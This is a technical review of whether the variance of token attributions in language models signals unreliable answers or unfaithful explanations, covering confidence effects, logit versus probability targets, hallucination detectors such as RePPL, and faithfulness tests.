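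The ranking formula works less well for token attributions. In the four contexts of the earlier example, it gives token A a score of 11.3 and token B a score of 0.63, though both have a median of 0.40. This difference is reasonable for someone choosing which genes to test in a laboratory, but an auditor may care most about a token that determines the answer in a few contexts, and the formula would rank that token lower.

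Chiaburu and colleagues checked whether the variance of an explanation grows in proportion to the noise in the input, as it should if the explanation only passes the noise on. It did for occlusion, but for gradient methods on images of handwritten digits, the variance stayed equally high however small they made the noise. The network's activation function, ReLU, which has a kink at zero, seems to cause this plateau, because the plateau disappeared when they removed ReLU. LIME and KernelSHAP also have a plateau, which Chiaburu and colleagues attribute to the methods' random sampling. Attribution variance can therefore be large even when the noise in the input is small.

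### How variance can restate confidence

Attribution variance also has a mechanical link to the model's confidence. Let $p$ be the probability of the answer, and suppose the analyst explains $p$ with gradients. Write $s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for the log-odds of the answer. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}.$$

*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) derives the same factor for the answer's own logit. The factor is largest at $p = 0.5$ and falls towards zero as the model becomes certain. Variance depends on the square of this factor, so it falls much faster. In the table, the gradients of the log-odds vary equally at every level of confidence.

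| $p$ | Factor for $p$: $p(1-p)$ | Factor for $\log p$: $1-p$ | Variance of the scores for $p$, relative to $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.0016 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000016 |

As the answer's probability $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the attribution scores shrink by a factor of 25 and their variance by a factor of about 640, with no change in how steadily the model uses its evidence. High variance will therefore flag wrong answers if they tend to have lower probabilities, but the probability itself would flag them after a single run.

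Changes in the model's confidence between contexts also create variance in attributions. Suppose a token's score for the log-odds of an answer is 2 in two contexts, but the model gives the answer a probability of 0.60 in one and 0.95 in the other. The token's scores for the probability are then 0.48 and 0.095. A heat map of these scores would show a fivefold drop caused entirely by the change in confidence.

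Occlusion has the same problem in a milder form. If removing a token lowers the log-odds by 1, the probability falls by 0.23 if it started at 0.5, but by only 0.017 if it started at 0.99.

For long answers, the link between low confidence and high variance can reverse. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.005. When $p$ is this small, $p(1-p)$ is close to $p$, so attribution scores that scale with it are smaller and vary less for less confident answers. A study that used whole-answer probabilities could therefore find higher variance for correct answers, but this would not show whether the explanations are reliable.

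### Remedies

One remedy is to explain the logit instead of the probability, since the logit has no such factor. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) gives an extreme example, in which an image classifier identified an axolotl with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. The heat map for the logit highlighted the animal, but the one for the probability did not.

Logits have a weakness of their own. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that adding the same quantity $t$ to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged:

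$$\frac{e^{z_c + t}}{\sum_i e^{z_i + t}} = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}.$$

If $t$ depends on the input, the gradients of the logits change but the model's behaviour does not. Two training runs could produce models that behave identically near an input but have very different logit attributions. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses this to tamper with a classifier. The altered network gave the same outputs as the original, but its logit heat map for an image of a soccer ball was badly distorted.

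A class's logit also doesn't account for the scores of competing classes. In a picture with a tiger cat and a boxer dog, the logit heat map for the cat highlighted the dog. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* proposes adding the logit and the log-probability, which worked for both the cat and the axolotl. But the sum still changes when $t$ is added, because it contains a logit.

Lerma and Lucas suggest using the log-probability instead. This works for very small probabilities, but the table shows that it doesn't help at high confidence, where its factor of $1-p$ also goes to zero. The log-odds have neither problem, because $t$ cancels and no factor shrinks the gradient. But when $p = 0.99$, the log-odds compare the answer with whatever tokens share the last 1% of the probability, which may be an odd assortment.

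Removing the softmax can also make attributions noisier. Miglani and colleagues studied integrated gradients for image classifiers, with the logit as the target. Gradients from the part of the path after the logit had reached 90% of its total rise were noisy, yet they contributed more to the scores than gradients from the earlier part. Leaving out the later part made the explanations more faithful on a removal test and less sensitive to small changes in the image. The softmax factor reduces some of this noise when the output is close to 1, so switching to logits may raise the variance for reasons unrelated to context.

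Normalising the scores is simpler because, with gradient times input, every token's score in a given context has the same factor $p(1-p)$, which cancels from shares, ranks and cosine similarity. The factor cancels only roughly for integrated gradients, where $p$ changes along the path. In the axolotl example, normalising would divide one number near zero by another, so the result could be mostly rounding error.

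Chiaburu and colleagues normalise the total variance by the size of a reference explanation $\phi$ with $m$ scores:

$$\mathrm{MUE} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} V_i}{m\,\|\phi\|^2}.$$

For tokens A and B, this gives 0.19 when context 1 is the reference and 0.05 when context 2 is the reference. An average over all the contexts would be a safer denominator.

The most direct remedy is to control for confidence, for example by comparing only answers with similar probabilities. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, did this for the stability of answers. They asked models questions about images, then asked again with 27 slightly altered versions of each image and with rephrased questions. In one case, shifting the picture by two pixels changed the answer to a question about whether it showed two monarch butterflies.

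Questions that were stable under changes to the image also tended to be stable under rephrasing. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspected that both might simply reflect confidence, so they measured how much information one kind of instability carries about the other, with and without conditioning on confidence $C$:

$$\frac{I(H_V; H_L \mid C)}{I(H_V; H_L)} = 0.276.$$

$H_V$ and $H_L$ are the entropies of the answers under changes to the image and to the language. Confidence accounted for nearly three quarters of the shared information. The correlations they report point the same way. Image stability correlates at 0.26 with phrasing stability and at 0.76 with confidence, and phrasing stability correlates at 0.28 with confidence. The partial correlation, which removes the linear effect of confidence, is

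$$\frac{0.26 - 0.28 \times 0.76}{\sqrt{(1-0.28^2)(1-0.76^2)}} \approx 0.08.$$

The remaining quarter may be slightly too high, because conditional information is often overestimated when data are limited. However, the weak link between phrasing stability and confidence is encouraging for research on text, because stability may contain information that confidence lacks, although it may also just be a noisier measurement. A study of attribution variance would need the same kind of control, with correctness or faithfulness as the outcome.

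### An early test of uncertainty against explanation quality

Marjanović and colleagues asked whether a model's uncertainty about its answer indicates the quality of its explanation. They trained five language models with fewer than a billion parameters (BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, GPT-2 medium and OPT-350M) to classify texts from three datasets. SST-2 contains film reviews, SemEval contains tweets labelled by sentiment, and HateXplain contains social media posts labelled for hate speech. People had marked the important words in all the test texts.

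The experiments altered between 5% and 95% of the words in seven ways: replacing words with a mask token, an "unknown" token or a synonym, inserting or swapping characters, imitating typing errors, and rewriting words in "leetspeak", where "artful" becomes "@r7ful". The attributions came from four gradient methods: gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The measures of uncertainty were the entropy of the prediction and the entropy under Monte Carlo dropout.

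They then correlated uncertainty with plausibility (how well the attributions matched the marked words) for texts the model had classified correctly. If uncertain answers came with poor explanations, the correlations would be negative. The ranges below cover all models and attribution methods.

| Dataset | Test texts | Prediction entropy, original texts | Dropout entropy, original texts | Prediction entropy, with altered texts | Dropout entropy, with altered texts |
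|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 62 | −0.21 to 0.12 | −0.37 to 0.04 | −0.15 to 0.00 | −0.38 to −0.07 |
| SemEval | 1,659 | 0.18 to 0.25 | 0.18 to 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.17 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| HateXplain | 1,142 | 0.26 to 0.57 | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.11 to 0.45 | 0.10 to 0.45 |

Only SST-2 shows the expected sign, and the correlations there are weak. It is also by far the smallest dataset, with 62 texts. At that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 in either direction to be unlikely to be due to chance, and on the original texts only two of RoBERTa's dropout correlations do. On the two larger datasets, explanations were more plausible when the model was less certain.

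Marjanović and colleagues suggest that training on noisy social media text teaches models to find the important words even when they are unsure. But they did not vary the training data, and the three datasets differ in much more than noise. They also note that leetspeak and "unknown" tokens made models more confident on HateXplain while making their explanations less plausible, which would produce a positive correlation. However, the correlation was stronger on the original texts, so the added noise cannot be the main reason for it.

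Text length could also explain why uncertainty and plausibility rise together, even if the attributions are no better. If people marked half the words in a short text, even a random ranking would match their choices fairly well, and the model may also be less certain because a short text gives it less information. The SemEval results are consistent with this explanation, since the correlations hardly differ across five models and four methods, which suggests that something in the texts drives them.

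Some of the figures need checking. For OPT, guided backpropagation and gradient times input have the same correlations to three decimal places in every condition, and so do integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Results from different methods are very unlikely to match this exactly on three datasets.

The finding closest to claim B, that high variance marks an unreliable answer, comes from Marjanović and colleagues. Leetspeak sharply reduced BERT's accuracy on SST-2, but both measures of uncertainty rose little or not at all. The scores from three of the four attribution methods changed more under leetspeak than under synonyms, which did little harm to accuracy. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that unstable attributions may reveal problems when a model is overconfident. However, they compared types of noise, and did not show that unstable attributions identify the individual texts that a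 model gets wrong. The researchers also kept the cases in which the noise changed the prediction, so some of the instability may result from the new answer.

The study also doesn't test claim A, that high variance marks an unfaithful explanation, because it measures plausibility, which is different from faithfulness. Marjanović and colleagues defend the measure by showing that altering the words people had marked hurt accuracy more than altering words chosen by gradients or at random. This is decent evidence that the models used the marked words. The evidence for gradients is weaker, since altering the words they chose hurt accuracy more than altering random words only when few words changed.

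Later studies have asked related questions about other kinds of explanation in larger models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, explain their answers in words. They counted an explanation as faithful if it helped a second model predict the first model's answers to similar questions. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, and they helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (2023) found that more confident explanations tended to be more faithful.

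*ViTaB-A* (2026) reports a less favourable result. When models read images of tables and pointed to the evidence for an answer, their confidence had no consistent relation to whether they pointed to the right place. Neither 2026 study computed token attributions, so they do not show whether the pattern found in small classifiers in 2024 holds for current language models.

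## Whether attribution variance detects wrong answers

Claim B is that high attribution variance is a sign of an unreliable answer. The most direct test of it is *RePPL*, a hallucination detector that relies partly on the variance of attributions. It has the model answer the same prompt ten times, so the only context that varies is the model's own sampled continuation. Its results therefore don't show how attributions change when someone rewords the prompt or adds a passage to it.

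RePPL opens with the example question "Who owns Perplexity?". Llama-3.1-8B gave the false answer "Jascha Stoever" with high probability, so a detector based only on token probabilities would have missed the error. The RePPL team hoped that unstable attention to the question would reveal it.

### How RePPL scores an answer

RePPL judges the model's "greedy" answer, which the model produces by choosing the most probable token at every step. The model then samples ten more answers at random. For each sample, RePPL averages the attention weights over all layers and heads, and then over the answer's tokens, which gives each prompt token one attribution per sample.

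Next, RePPL computes each prompt token's coefficient of variation $r_i$ over the ten samples and converts it into a number between 0 and 1, $\hat p_i = 1/(1+r_i)$, which plays the role of a probability. The average negative logarithm over the $T_0$ prompt tokens is InnerPPL:

$$\mathrm{InnerPPL} = -\frac{1}{T_0}\sum_{i=1}^{T_0}\log \hat p_i = \frac{1}{T_0}\sum_{i=1}^{T_0}\log(1+r_i).$$

Suppose tokens A and B from the earlier example made up the whole prompt, and their four contexts were four sampled answers. Their values of $\hat p$ would be about 0.97 and 0.61, and InnerPPL would be 0.26.

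The other half of the score, OuterPPL, measures how unsure the model was of the greedy answer. If that answer has $S$ tokens with probabilities $p_g$, and the sampled answers have an average length of $\bar S$, then

$$\mathrm{OuterPPL} = -\frac{1}{\bar S}\sum_{g=1}^{S}\log p_g.$$

Ordinary log-perplexity divides by $S$. The team chose $\bar S$ instead because greedy answers tended to be shorter than sampled ones when the model was certain, but about equally long when it hallucinated.

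Apart from a minus sign, the final score is

$$(\mathrm{InnerPPL} + \epsilon) \times \mathrm{OuterPPL}, \qquad \epsilon = 0.005.$$

For a three-token greedy answer in which each token has a probability of 0.8, and samples of the same average length, OuterPPL is 0.22 and the final score is 0.06. The team recommends setting $\epsilon$ to between a tenth and a fifth of the average InnerPPL, which implies that the average InnerPPL is 0.025 to 0.05. Attention to a typical prompt token therefore varies by only a few per cent between samples, about as little as token A's score does.

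### What RePPL detected

The team tested RePPL on about 27,500 questions from four datasets: TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which contain factual questions without a passage, and CoQA and SQuAD, which include one. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. An answer counted as a hallucination if a small text-comparison model scored its similarity to the reference answer below 0.9.

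The main measure was AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. With the four datasets merged, RePPL's AUC averaged 0.833 over the three models. The next best method, at 0.808, was EigenScore, which measures how widely the sampled answers spread out in the model's internal representations. Perplexity, which needs only one answer, averaged 0.775.

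The results for Qwen2.5-7B show how much each half of RePPL contributes. The figures are AUCs in per cent.

| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 74.9 | 83.6 | 76.8 | 75.5 |
| OuterPPL | 78.2 | 84.1 | 77.7 | 76.1 |
| InnerPPL | 83.2 | 80.1 | 76.3 | 75.3 |
| EigenScore | 83.0 | 82.5 | 79.5 | 77.3 |
| RePPL | 83.5 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 78.1 |

Attribution variance across samples predicts wrong answers, since InnerPPL does far better than guessing. On three of the four datasets, however, perplexity computed from a single answer predicts them slightly better. Adding InnerPPL to OuterPPL improves detection by 5.3 points on CoQA, about 2 on Natural Questions and SQuAD, and 0.5 on TriviaQA. The team reports no error bars, so the gain on TriviaQA may be due to chance.

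Two of the three classifiers that the team trained on the model's hidden states did better still, scoring 0.856 to 0.915 on the merged data, depending on the model, against 0.825 to 0.837 for RePPL. However, the classifiers need thousands of labelled answers, while RePPL needs none.

### Varied attributions or varied answers

With the model and prompt fixed, attention weights depend only on the text of the sampled answer. Ten identical answers therefore produce identical attention weights and an InnerPPL of zero. Anything InnerPPL detects must come from differences between the answers, so it may be an indirect measure of how varied they are.

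EigenScore measures that variety more directly. It beats InnerPPL on three of the four datasets in the table and is within 0.2 points on CoQA. The team did not test OuterPPL multiplied by EigenScore, so any good measure of variety might provide the same gain as InnerPPL. But InnerPPL beats semantic entropy, which groups the samples by meaning, by 3 to 15 points on all four datasets. Attention may therefore reflect useful differences that grouping by meaning discards.

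Answer length is a more mundane possibility. Averaging over an answer's tokens removes only part of the effect of length, not all of it as the team argues. Each answer token divides its attention between the prompt and the answer so far, which leaves less for the prompt as the answer grows. With a 50-token prompt and an imaginary model that gives all earlier tokens equal weight, each prompt token would get an average weight of 0.0198 from a two-token answer and 0.0181 from a twelve-token answer. If half the samples had each length, every prompt token would have a coefficient of variation of 0.045, and InnerPPL would be 0.044. This is within the range of typical values implied by the choice of $\epsilon$, even though the model's attention is always even. Real attention is far from even, so the calculation shows only that length could matter.

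Answer length alone is a surprisingly good detector of wrong answers. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers per question and computed the standard deviation of their lengths. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, with example answers in the prompt, this gave an AUC of 0.806, compared with 0.762 for EigenScore. It worked less well for a Mistral model, averaging 0.610 over three datasets. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. They did not test RePPL, but OuterPPL includes length by design, and the RePPL team did not compare its method with a detector based on length alone.

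The labels could make this problem worse. A right answer in a long sentence may have a similarity below 0.9 to a two-word reference answer, and would then count as a hallucination. Any detector that flagged the answer because of its length would be scored as correct. When Janiak and colleagues replaced labels based on word overlap with the judgements of a language model, EigenScore's AUC for Mistral on one dataset fell from 0.873 to 0.669. Labels based on text representations did not solve the problem, since one such measure, BERTScore, agreed with the judge even less than word overlap did. The RePPL team repeated its test with word-overlap labels, which have the same weakness.

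*RePPL* also tries to show that its scores identify the prompt tokens that cause uncertainty. It discards the lowest 75% of the token scores and recomputes the AUC from the rest. On TriviaQA, InnerPPL's AUC fell only from 79.7% to 78.6%. But this test removes parts of the score and leaves the prompt unchanged, so the small drop means that the largest terms dominate the average. It is little evidence that the highlighted words caused the wrong answer. The paper treats a smaller drop as a sign of a more faithful explanation, yet two baselines based on raw attention dropped by only 0.2 and 0.4 points, though from much lower AUCs.

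The team also found that tokens with high average attention tend to have low uncertainty scores. It takes this as a sign of disordered attention during hallucination, but the pattern could arise simply because the coefficient of variation divides by the average.

### Errors that the model repeats

If a model gives the same wrong answer in all ten samples, InnerPPL is zero. High confidence lowers the score further, since RePPL multiplies its InnerPPL and OuterPPL terms. Raising the probability of every answer token from 0.8 to 0.99 reduces OuterPPL by a factor of 22, and InnerPPL would have to rise by an even larger factor to compensate, because $\epsilon$ stays the same. The team acknowledges that RePPL mainly detects hallucinations that come with uncertainty and may miss confident ones.

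Repeated errors are common when the prompt itself is the problem. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) separates errors due to missing knowledge, such as invented details about something that doesn't exist, from errors that contradict the prompt or go beyond it. Semantic entropy was the best detector of the first kind. But for passages that contradict themselves, both semantic entropy and EigenScore had an AUC of 0.47 with Qwen2.5-7B, slightly worse than guessing. Hajji and colleagues conclude that contradictory passages lead to consistent answers. InnerPPL would probably fail for the same reason, but they did not test it.

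A score that uses attention reached 0.72 on the same passages. It varies nothing, because it needs only one answer. Hajji and colleagues adapted it from RAUQ, a method that Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) describe in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* and that adds less than 1% to the running time. RAUQ passes confidence from each answer token to the next:

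$$c_t = \alpha\, p_t + (1-\alpha)\, a_t\, c_{t-1}.$$

Here $p_t$ is the token's probability, $a_t$ is an attention weight and $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The uncertainty score is the average of $-\log c_t$. In the original method, $a_t$ is the attention to the previous token. Hajji and colleagues replace it with the average attention to the prompt tokens, reasoning that a model that gives little attention to the prompt is more likely to contradict it.

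It is doubtful that attention explains the improvement. The attention weights for $m$ prompt tokens sum to at most 1, so their average is at most $1/m$, or 0.005 for a prompt of 200 tokens. The second term then almost vanishes for most tokens, leaving $c_t \approx \alpha p_t$. If the first token simply starts with its own probability, the score for an answer of $T$ tokens is roughly the logarithm of its perplexity plus

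$$-\Big(1-\frac{1}{T}\Big)\log\alpha,$$

which grows with the length of the answer. Perplexity alone scored 0.50 on these passages, so much of the rise to 0.72 could come from length. A variant that averages attention over all earlier tokens, including those of the answer, had the same AUC to three decimal places. Hajji and colleagues attribute this match to low attention values.

Better evidence that attention carries information about errors comes from van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*. This method also needs only one answer and varies nothing. For each attention head, van Dijk measures how far its weights $P$ over $T$ tokens depart from an even spread:

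$$D = \log T - H(P),$$

where $H(P)$ is the entropy of the weights. A classifier trained on the values for all heads had an AUC of 0.835 to 0.846 on TriviaQA for three small models. Since $D$ contains $\log T$, it could have been another measure of length, but van Dijk checked the lengths of the prompt and the answer separately and found that neither was a good predictor of correctness.

van Dijk expects attention to be diffuse when a model lacks knowledge, but concentrated on misleading tokens when it is confidently wrong. The classifier can give each head a positive or negative weight, so its success doesn't show which of these patterns is more common. Nor does it support claim B in particular, because the signal is how concentrated attention is in one context, and not how much it changes between contexts.

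### Misleading passages and confident errors

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, varied the context in the prompt but measured output uncertainty instead of attributions. They asked three models the same questions with no passage, a correct passage, or a passage that another model had rewritten to include plausible errors. They sampled 15 answers in each condition for 3,000 questions.

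For most questions, nearly all the answers were right when the passages were correct and wrong when they were misleading. Zhou and colleagues then looked at questions that the models usually answered correctly without a passage but incorrectly after reading a misleading one. The models' token-level uncertainty on these questions stayed low or fell, despite the conflict between the passage and their usual answer.

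In one example, Qwen2.5-7B answered "Joe" when asked who the president of the United States was, with a logit of 30.6 against 25.9 for the next most likely token. The model became more certain after reading a false statement that "Oliver Trump" had won the election. It then began its answer with "Ol", whose logit of 45.3 was 13 above that of the next most likely token.

The measurements behind the general result are weaker. Zhou and colleagues treat large logits as strong evidence, but adding the same constant to every logit changes their uncertainty measure without changing the model's probabilities. They also plot average uncertainty for only the most confident tokens in each answer, so uncertainty could have risen elsewhere in the answer without appearing in the plot.

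If the finding holds, detectors that sample answers from a single prompt may miss errors caused by a false passage in that prompt. The model may rely on the passage in every sample, in which case its attributions would vary little. Comparing prompts with and without the passage would expose the error, but the answer itself changes between them, and that change is visible without computing any attributions.

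### Comparing attributions from two models

Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, keep the input fixed and vary the model. They asked Qwen2.5-7B to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records and to name the five features that mattered most. They compared this list with the top five SHAP features of XGBoost, a model built from decision trees, which was right more often. With Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$, their disagreement score is

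$$\mathrm{ADS} = 1 - \tau,$$

which runs from 0 for the same order to 2 for the reverse order.

Qwen's stated confidence averaged about 0.94 whether or not its predictions were right, so it was no help in detecting errors. Dasula and colleagues therefore trained a second XGBoost model to predict whether Qwen was right about each patient, using the disagreement score and several related measures. Its AUC was 0.71 on 300 patients, compared with 0.53 for Qwen's stated confidence. A logistic regression with the same inputs had an AUC of only 0.55.

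Those inputs also included the first XGBoost model's confidence, which may account for part of the result. Qwen was right for 54% of patients when that confidence was low, 74% when it was medium and 65% when it was high. Decision trees can learn this rise and fall from the confidence value alone, but a logistic regression cannot. Ranking patients by these three bands gives an AUC of about 0.58 without any attributions. Finer bands might give a higher AUC, and Dasula and colleagues do not report results without confidence as an input.

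Their other results suggest that agreement between attributions can be superficial. When they added XGBoost's top features to a prompt with no worked examples, the disagreement score fell from 1.54 to 0.88, but accuracy rose only from 49% to 52%. Qwen was repeating the features from the prompt. Dasula and colleagues acknowledge that its lists were self-reports and may not reflect what its predictions depended on.

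### Changing the prompt and measuring again

Many detectors that alter the prompt do not track changes in attributions. Flouro and Chadwick reword the question but compare only the answers. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* adds noise to the embeddings of the preceding text and records the variance of each generated token's probability. If $f$ is the token's log-probability and the noise has a small variance $\sigma^2$, then

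$$\operatorname{Var}(f) \approx \sigma^2\,\|\nabla f\|^2.$$

This quantity is large when the gradient is large, even if the gradient is the same in every context. It therefore reflects the size of gradient attributions, not their variance.

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, come closer to testing claim B with a changing prompt. They start from the model's answer $y_c$ and a rival answer $y_a$. Their explanation target is the margin between the two,

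$$m(x) = \ell(y_c \mid x) - \ell(y_a \mid x),$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. To score a keyword $k$, they replace its embeddings with an average embedding and record the change, $u_k = m(x) - m(x_{\setminus k})$. This is a form of occlusion. They then remove an influential keyword from the prompt and score the remaining ones again, so each remaining keyword has an attribution in two contexts.

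A wrong answer may often depend on one misleading phrase. In one question, the model preferred Peter Higgs to the correct answer, Stephen Hawking, by a margin of 0.67. Removing the phrase "received an honorary doctorate" made it favour Hawking by 0.33. In another question, the model correctly favoured Shinya Yamanaka by 1.63, and removing the most influential phrase left a near tie. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) similarly finds that masking about two top-scoring tokens is enough, on average, to turn a model away from a wrong token.

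Tong and colleagues trained a classifier on the scores from both stages to predict whether the original answer was wrong. The table gives AUCs for Llama-3.1-8B. In ScientistQA, the model must choose which of two scientists fits a description. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and DROP contains questions about passages. SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with other answers sampled from the same model.

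| Detector | ScientistQA, facts known to the model | ScientistQA, all questions | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword removal | 0.910 | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.747 | 0.919 |
| Classifier on hidden states | 0.730 | 0.646 | 0.873 | 0.806 | 0.826 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.593 | 0.580 | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.765 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.518 | 0.528 | 0.708 | 0.503 | 0.752 |

These results are strong, and they cover the confident errors that sampling misses. After training only on questions about scientists, the classifier also reached an AUC of 0.931 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. It did worse on mathematics, where an error may develop over many steps instead of coming from one phrase.

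The method needs labelled answers for training and a rival answer for every question. In ScientistQA, the rival is always the correct answer when the model is wrong, which would not be true of an arbitrary rival. For GSM8K and DROP, a second language model proposes the rival. If the second model often proposes the correct answer, the detector may benefit from that model's knowledge as well as from the attributions.

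The success of keyword removal does not carry over to attribution variance, because the classifier uses the direction of each change, which variance ignores. Attribution size did not separate right answers from wrong ones. A keyword's average effect on the margin was 0.45 for wrong answers and 0.50 for right ones. The size of a change between contexts has a similar weakness. Suppose removing a misleading phrase raises a keyword's score from 0.1 to 0.9, the pattern Tong and colleagues expect for a wrong answer. In another prompt, removing good evidence lowers a keyword's score from 0.9 to 0.1, which fits a right answer. The variance is 0.16 in both cases.

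## Whether attribution variance detects unfaithful explanations

Claim A is that high attribution variance marks an unfaithful explanation, meaning one that does not match what the model's output depends on. A direct test needs a variance score and an independent faithfulness score for each of several hundred explanations. The researcher can then compute an AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen unfaithful explanation has higher variance than a randomly chosen faithful one. Existing studies cover parts of this test, but most report averages for a model or dataset, which don't show whether variance identifies individual unfaithful explanations.

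### Scoring the faithfulness of one explanation

Removing almost any tokens from a prompt lowers the probability of the answer, so a drop after removing the top-scored tokens proves little by itself. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, therefore compare the top-scored tokens with random sets of the same size. They keep the top 20% of tokens, delete or replace the rest, and compute how much of the prediction survives:

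$$\mathrm{NSR}(r) = \frac{s(x_r) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $s(x)$ is the model's score for its prediction on the full text, $s(x_r)$ is the score when only the set $r$ remains intact, and $s(\varnothing)$ is the score for an empty input. This is repeated with 50 random sets, and the explanation's win rate is the share of them that it beats.

In their example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, against 0.50 for an empty input. If the score is 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain, the explanation retains 79% of the signal. Beating 46 of the 50 random sets gives a win rate of 92%, which Basu and Chakraborty call strong faithfulness. Their formula for the p-value is less generous:

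$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random sets that do at least as well}\}}{50 + 1} = \frac{5}{51} \approx 0.10.$$

To get below 0.05, an explanation has to beat at least 49 of the 50 sets. That is very unlikely in a five-word text, which has only ten different word pairs. About five of the 50 random draws will therefore pick the same pair as the explanation and tie with it.

The random baseline can reverse a conclusion about faithfulness. Basu and Chakraborty also applied it to the written reasoning steps of ten models on six tasks. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on common-sense questions, the standard removal score was 0.95, which suggests that the removed steps were essential. But the win rate was only 19%, so removing random steps usually did at least as much damage. The two measures led to different conclusions in 44% of 120 such comparisons, and the standard score was nearly always the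 more favourable one.

Removing the tokens an explanation highlights and keeping only those tokens can give different verdicts on the explanation. If a prompt states a fact twice and the explanation highlights one copy, it would fail the removal test because the other copy still supports the answer, but it would pass the keeping test because one copy is enough. A careful study would therefore run both tests.

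The result also depends on what happens to the remaining tokens. When Basu and Chakraborty tested a small Llama model on judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention had a win rate of 86.4% if they deleted the other tokens, but 42.6% if they replaced them with tokens from other examples. For a Qwen model on the same task, the win rate was about 77% either way. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) found a similar problem when ranking attribution methods on 200 film review sentences. The rankings agreed across three editing models that rewrote the text, but not across simpler methods such as erasing or masking tokens. A direct test should use at least two kinds of replacement and treat an explanation as faithful only if it passes with each.

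Comparing explanations with human judgement can't replace these tests. On three models, Basu and Chakraborty found correlations below 0.04 between an explanation's win rate and its overlap with the words people had marked.

Mayne and colleagues offer another option, a test of whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs. Researchers could apply this test to token attributions, but if the related inputs were the same paraphrases used to compute the variance score, the two scores would not be independent.

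### Confidence, length and noise

Variance and faithfulness could be linked for reasons unrelated to context. When the model is unsure, raw attributions for a probability tend to be larger and more variable, and the denominator of NSR is small. With $s(x) = 0.52$ and $s(\varnothing) = 0.50$, a change of 0.01 in $s(x_r)$ moves NSR by 0.5. The win rate is less sensitive to a small denominator because every set has the same one, but the order of the sets reverses if the empty input scores higher than the full text and makes the denominator negative. An analyst should exclude these cases and compare explanations only at similar levels of confidence.

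Text length also affects both scores. Short texts limit the win rate, as in the film example, and long prompts dilute an average variance. Comparing explanations only among texts of similar length would remove most of this effect.

Estimator noise is harder to classify. LIME with too few samples gives unstable and inaccurate explanations, so variance would be a valid warning sign. But repeating LIME on the original prompt would reveal the same problem without paraphrases. The variance score should therefore be the variance between contexts after subtracting estimator noise. It should also detect unfaithful explanations better than signals that take less compute, such as the answer's probability and the error of LIME's linear fit.

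A study of this kind is feasible. With 500 explanations, 100 of them unfaithful, an AUC of 0.60 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.66. The study would take about 57,000 model runs with gradient times input, ten contexts, 50 random sets and two kinds of replacement. For 200-token prompts, using leave-one-out instead of gradient times input would raise this to just over a million runs.

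The faithfulness labels would still be noisy. An explanation that beats 60% of all possible random sets will often beat between 53% and 67% of a sample of 50. Errors of this size pull the measured AUC towards 0.5, so a weak result might need repeating with more random sets.

### From a variance score to a warning

Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, show how to use a variance score as a warning. They study fast explainers, which are models trained to predict Shapley values in a single run. These predictions are sometimes wrong. For one restaurant review that a model classified as negative, the fast explainer missed "not amazing" and highlighted "Better than".

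To detect such cases, Monteiro Paes and colleagues train several copies of the explainer with different random seeds and average the variance of their scores over all tokens. They then set a threshold on a separate calibration set:

$$t_\alpha = \min\{t : \Pr\nolimits_{\text{cal}}[V(x) \le t] \ge \alpha\}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$, the 80% of explanations with the lowest variance pass, and the rest go to a slower, more accurate method. Plotting the average error of the explanations that pass against $\alpha$ shows how much the warning helps. Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that their uncertainty scores came close to an ideal score based on the true errors.

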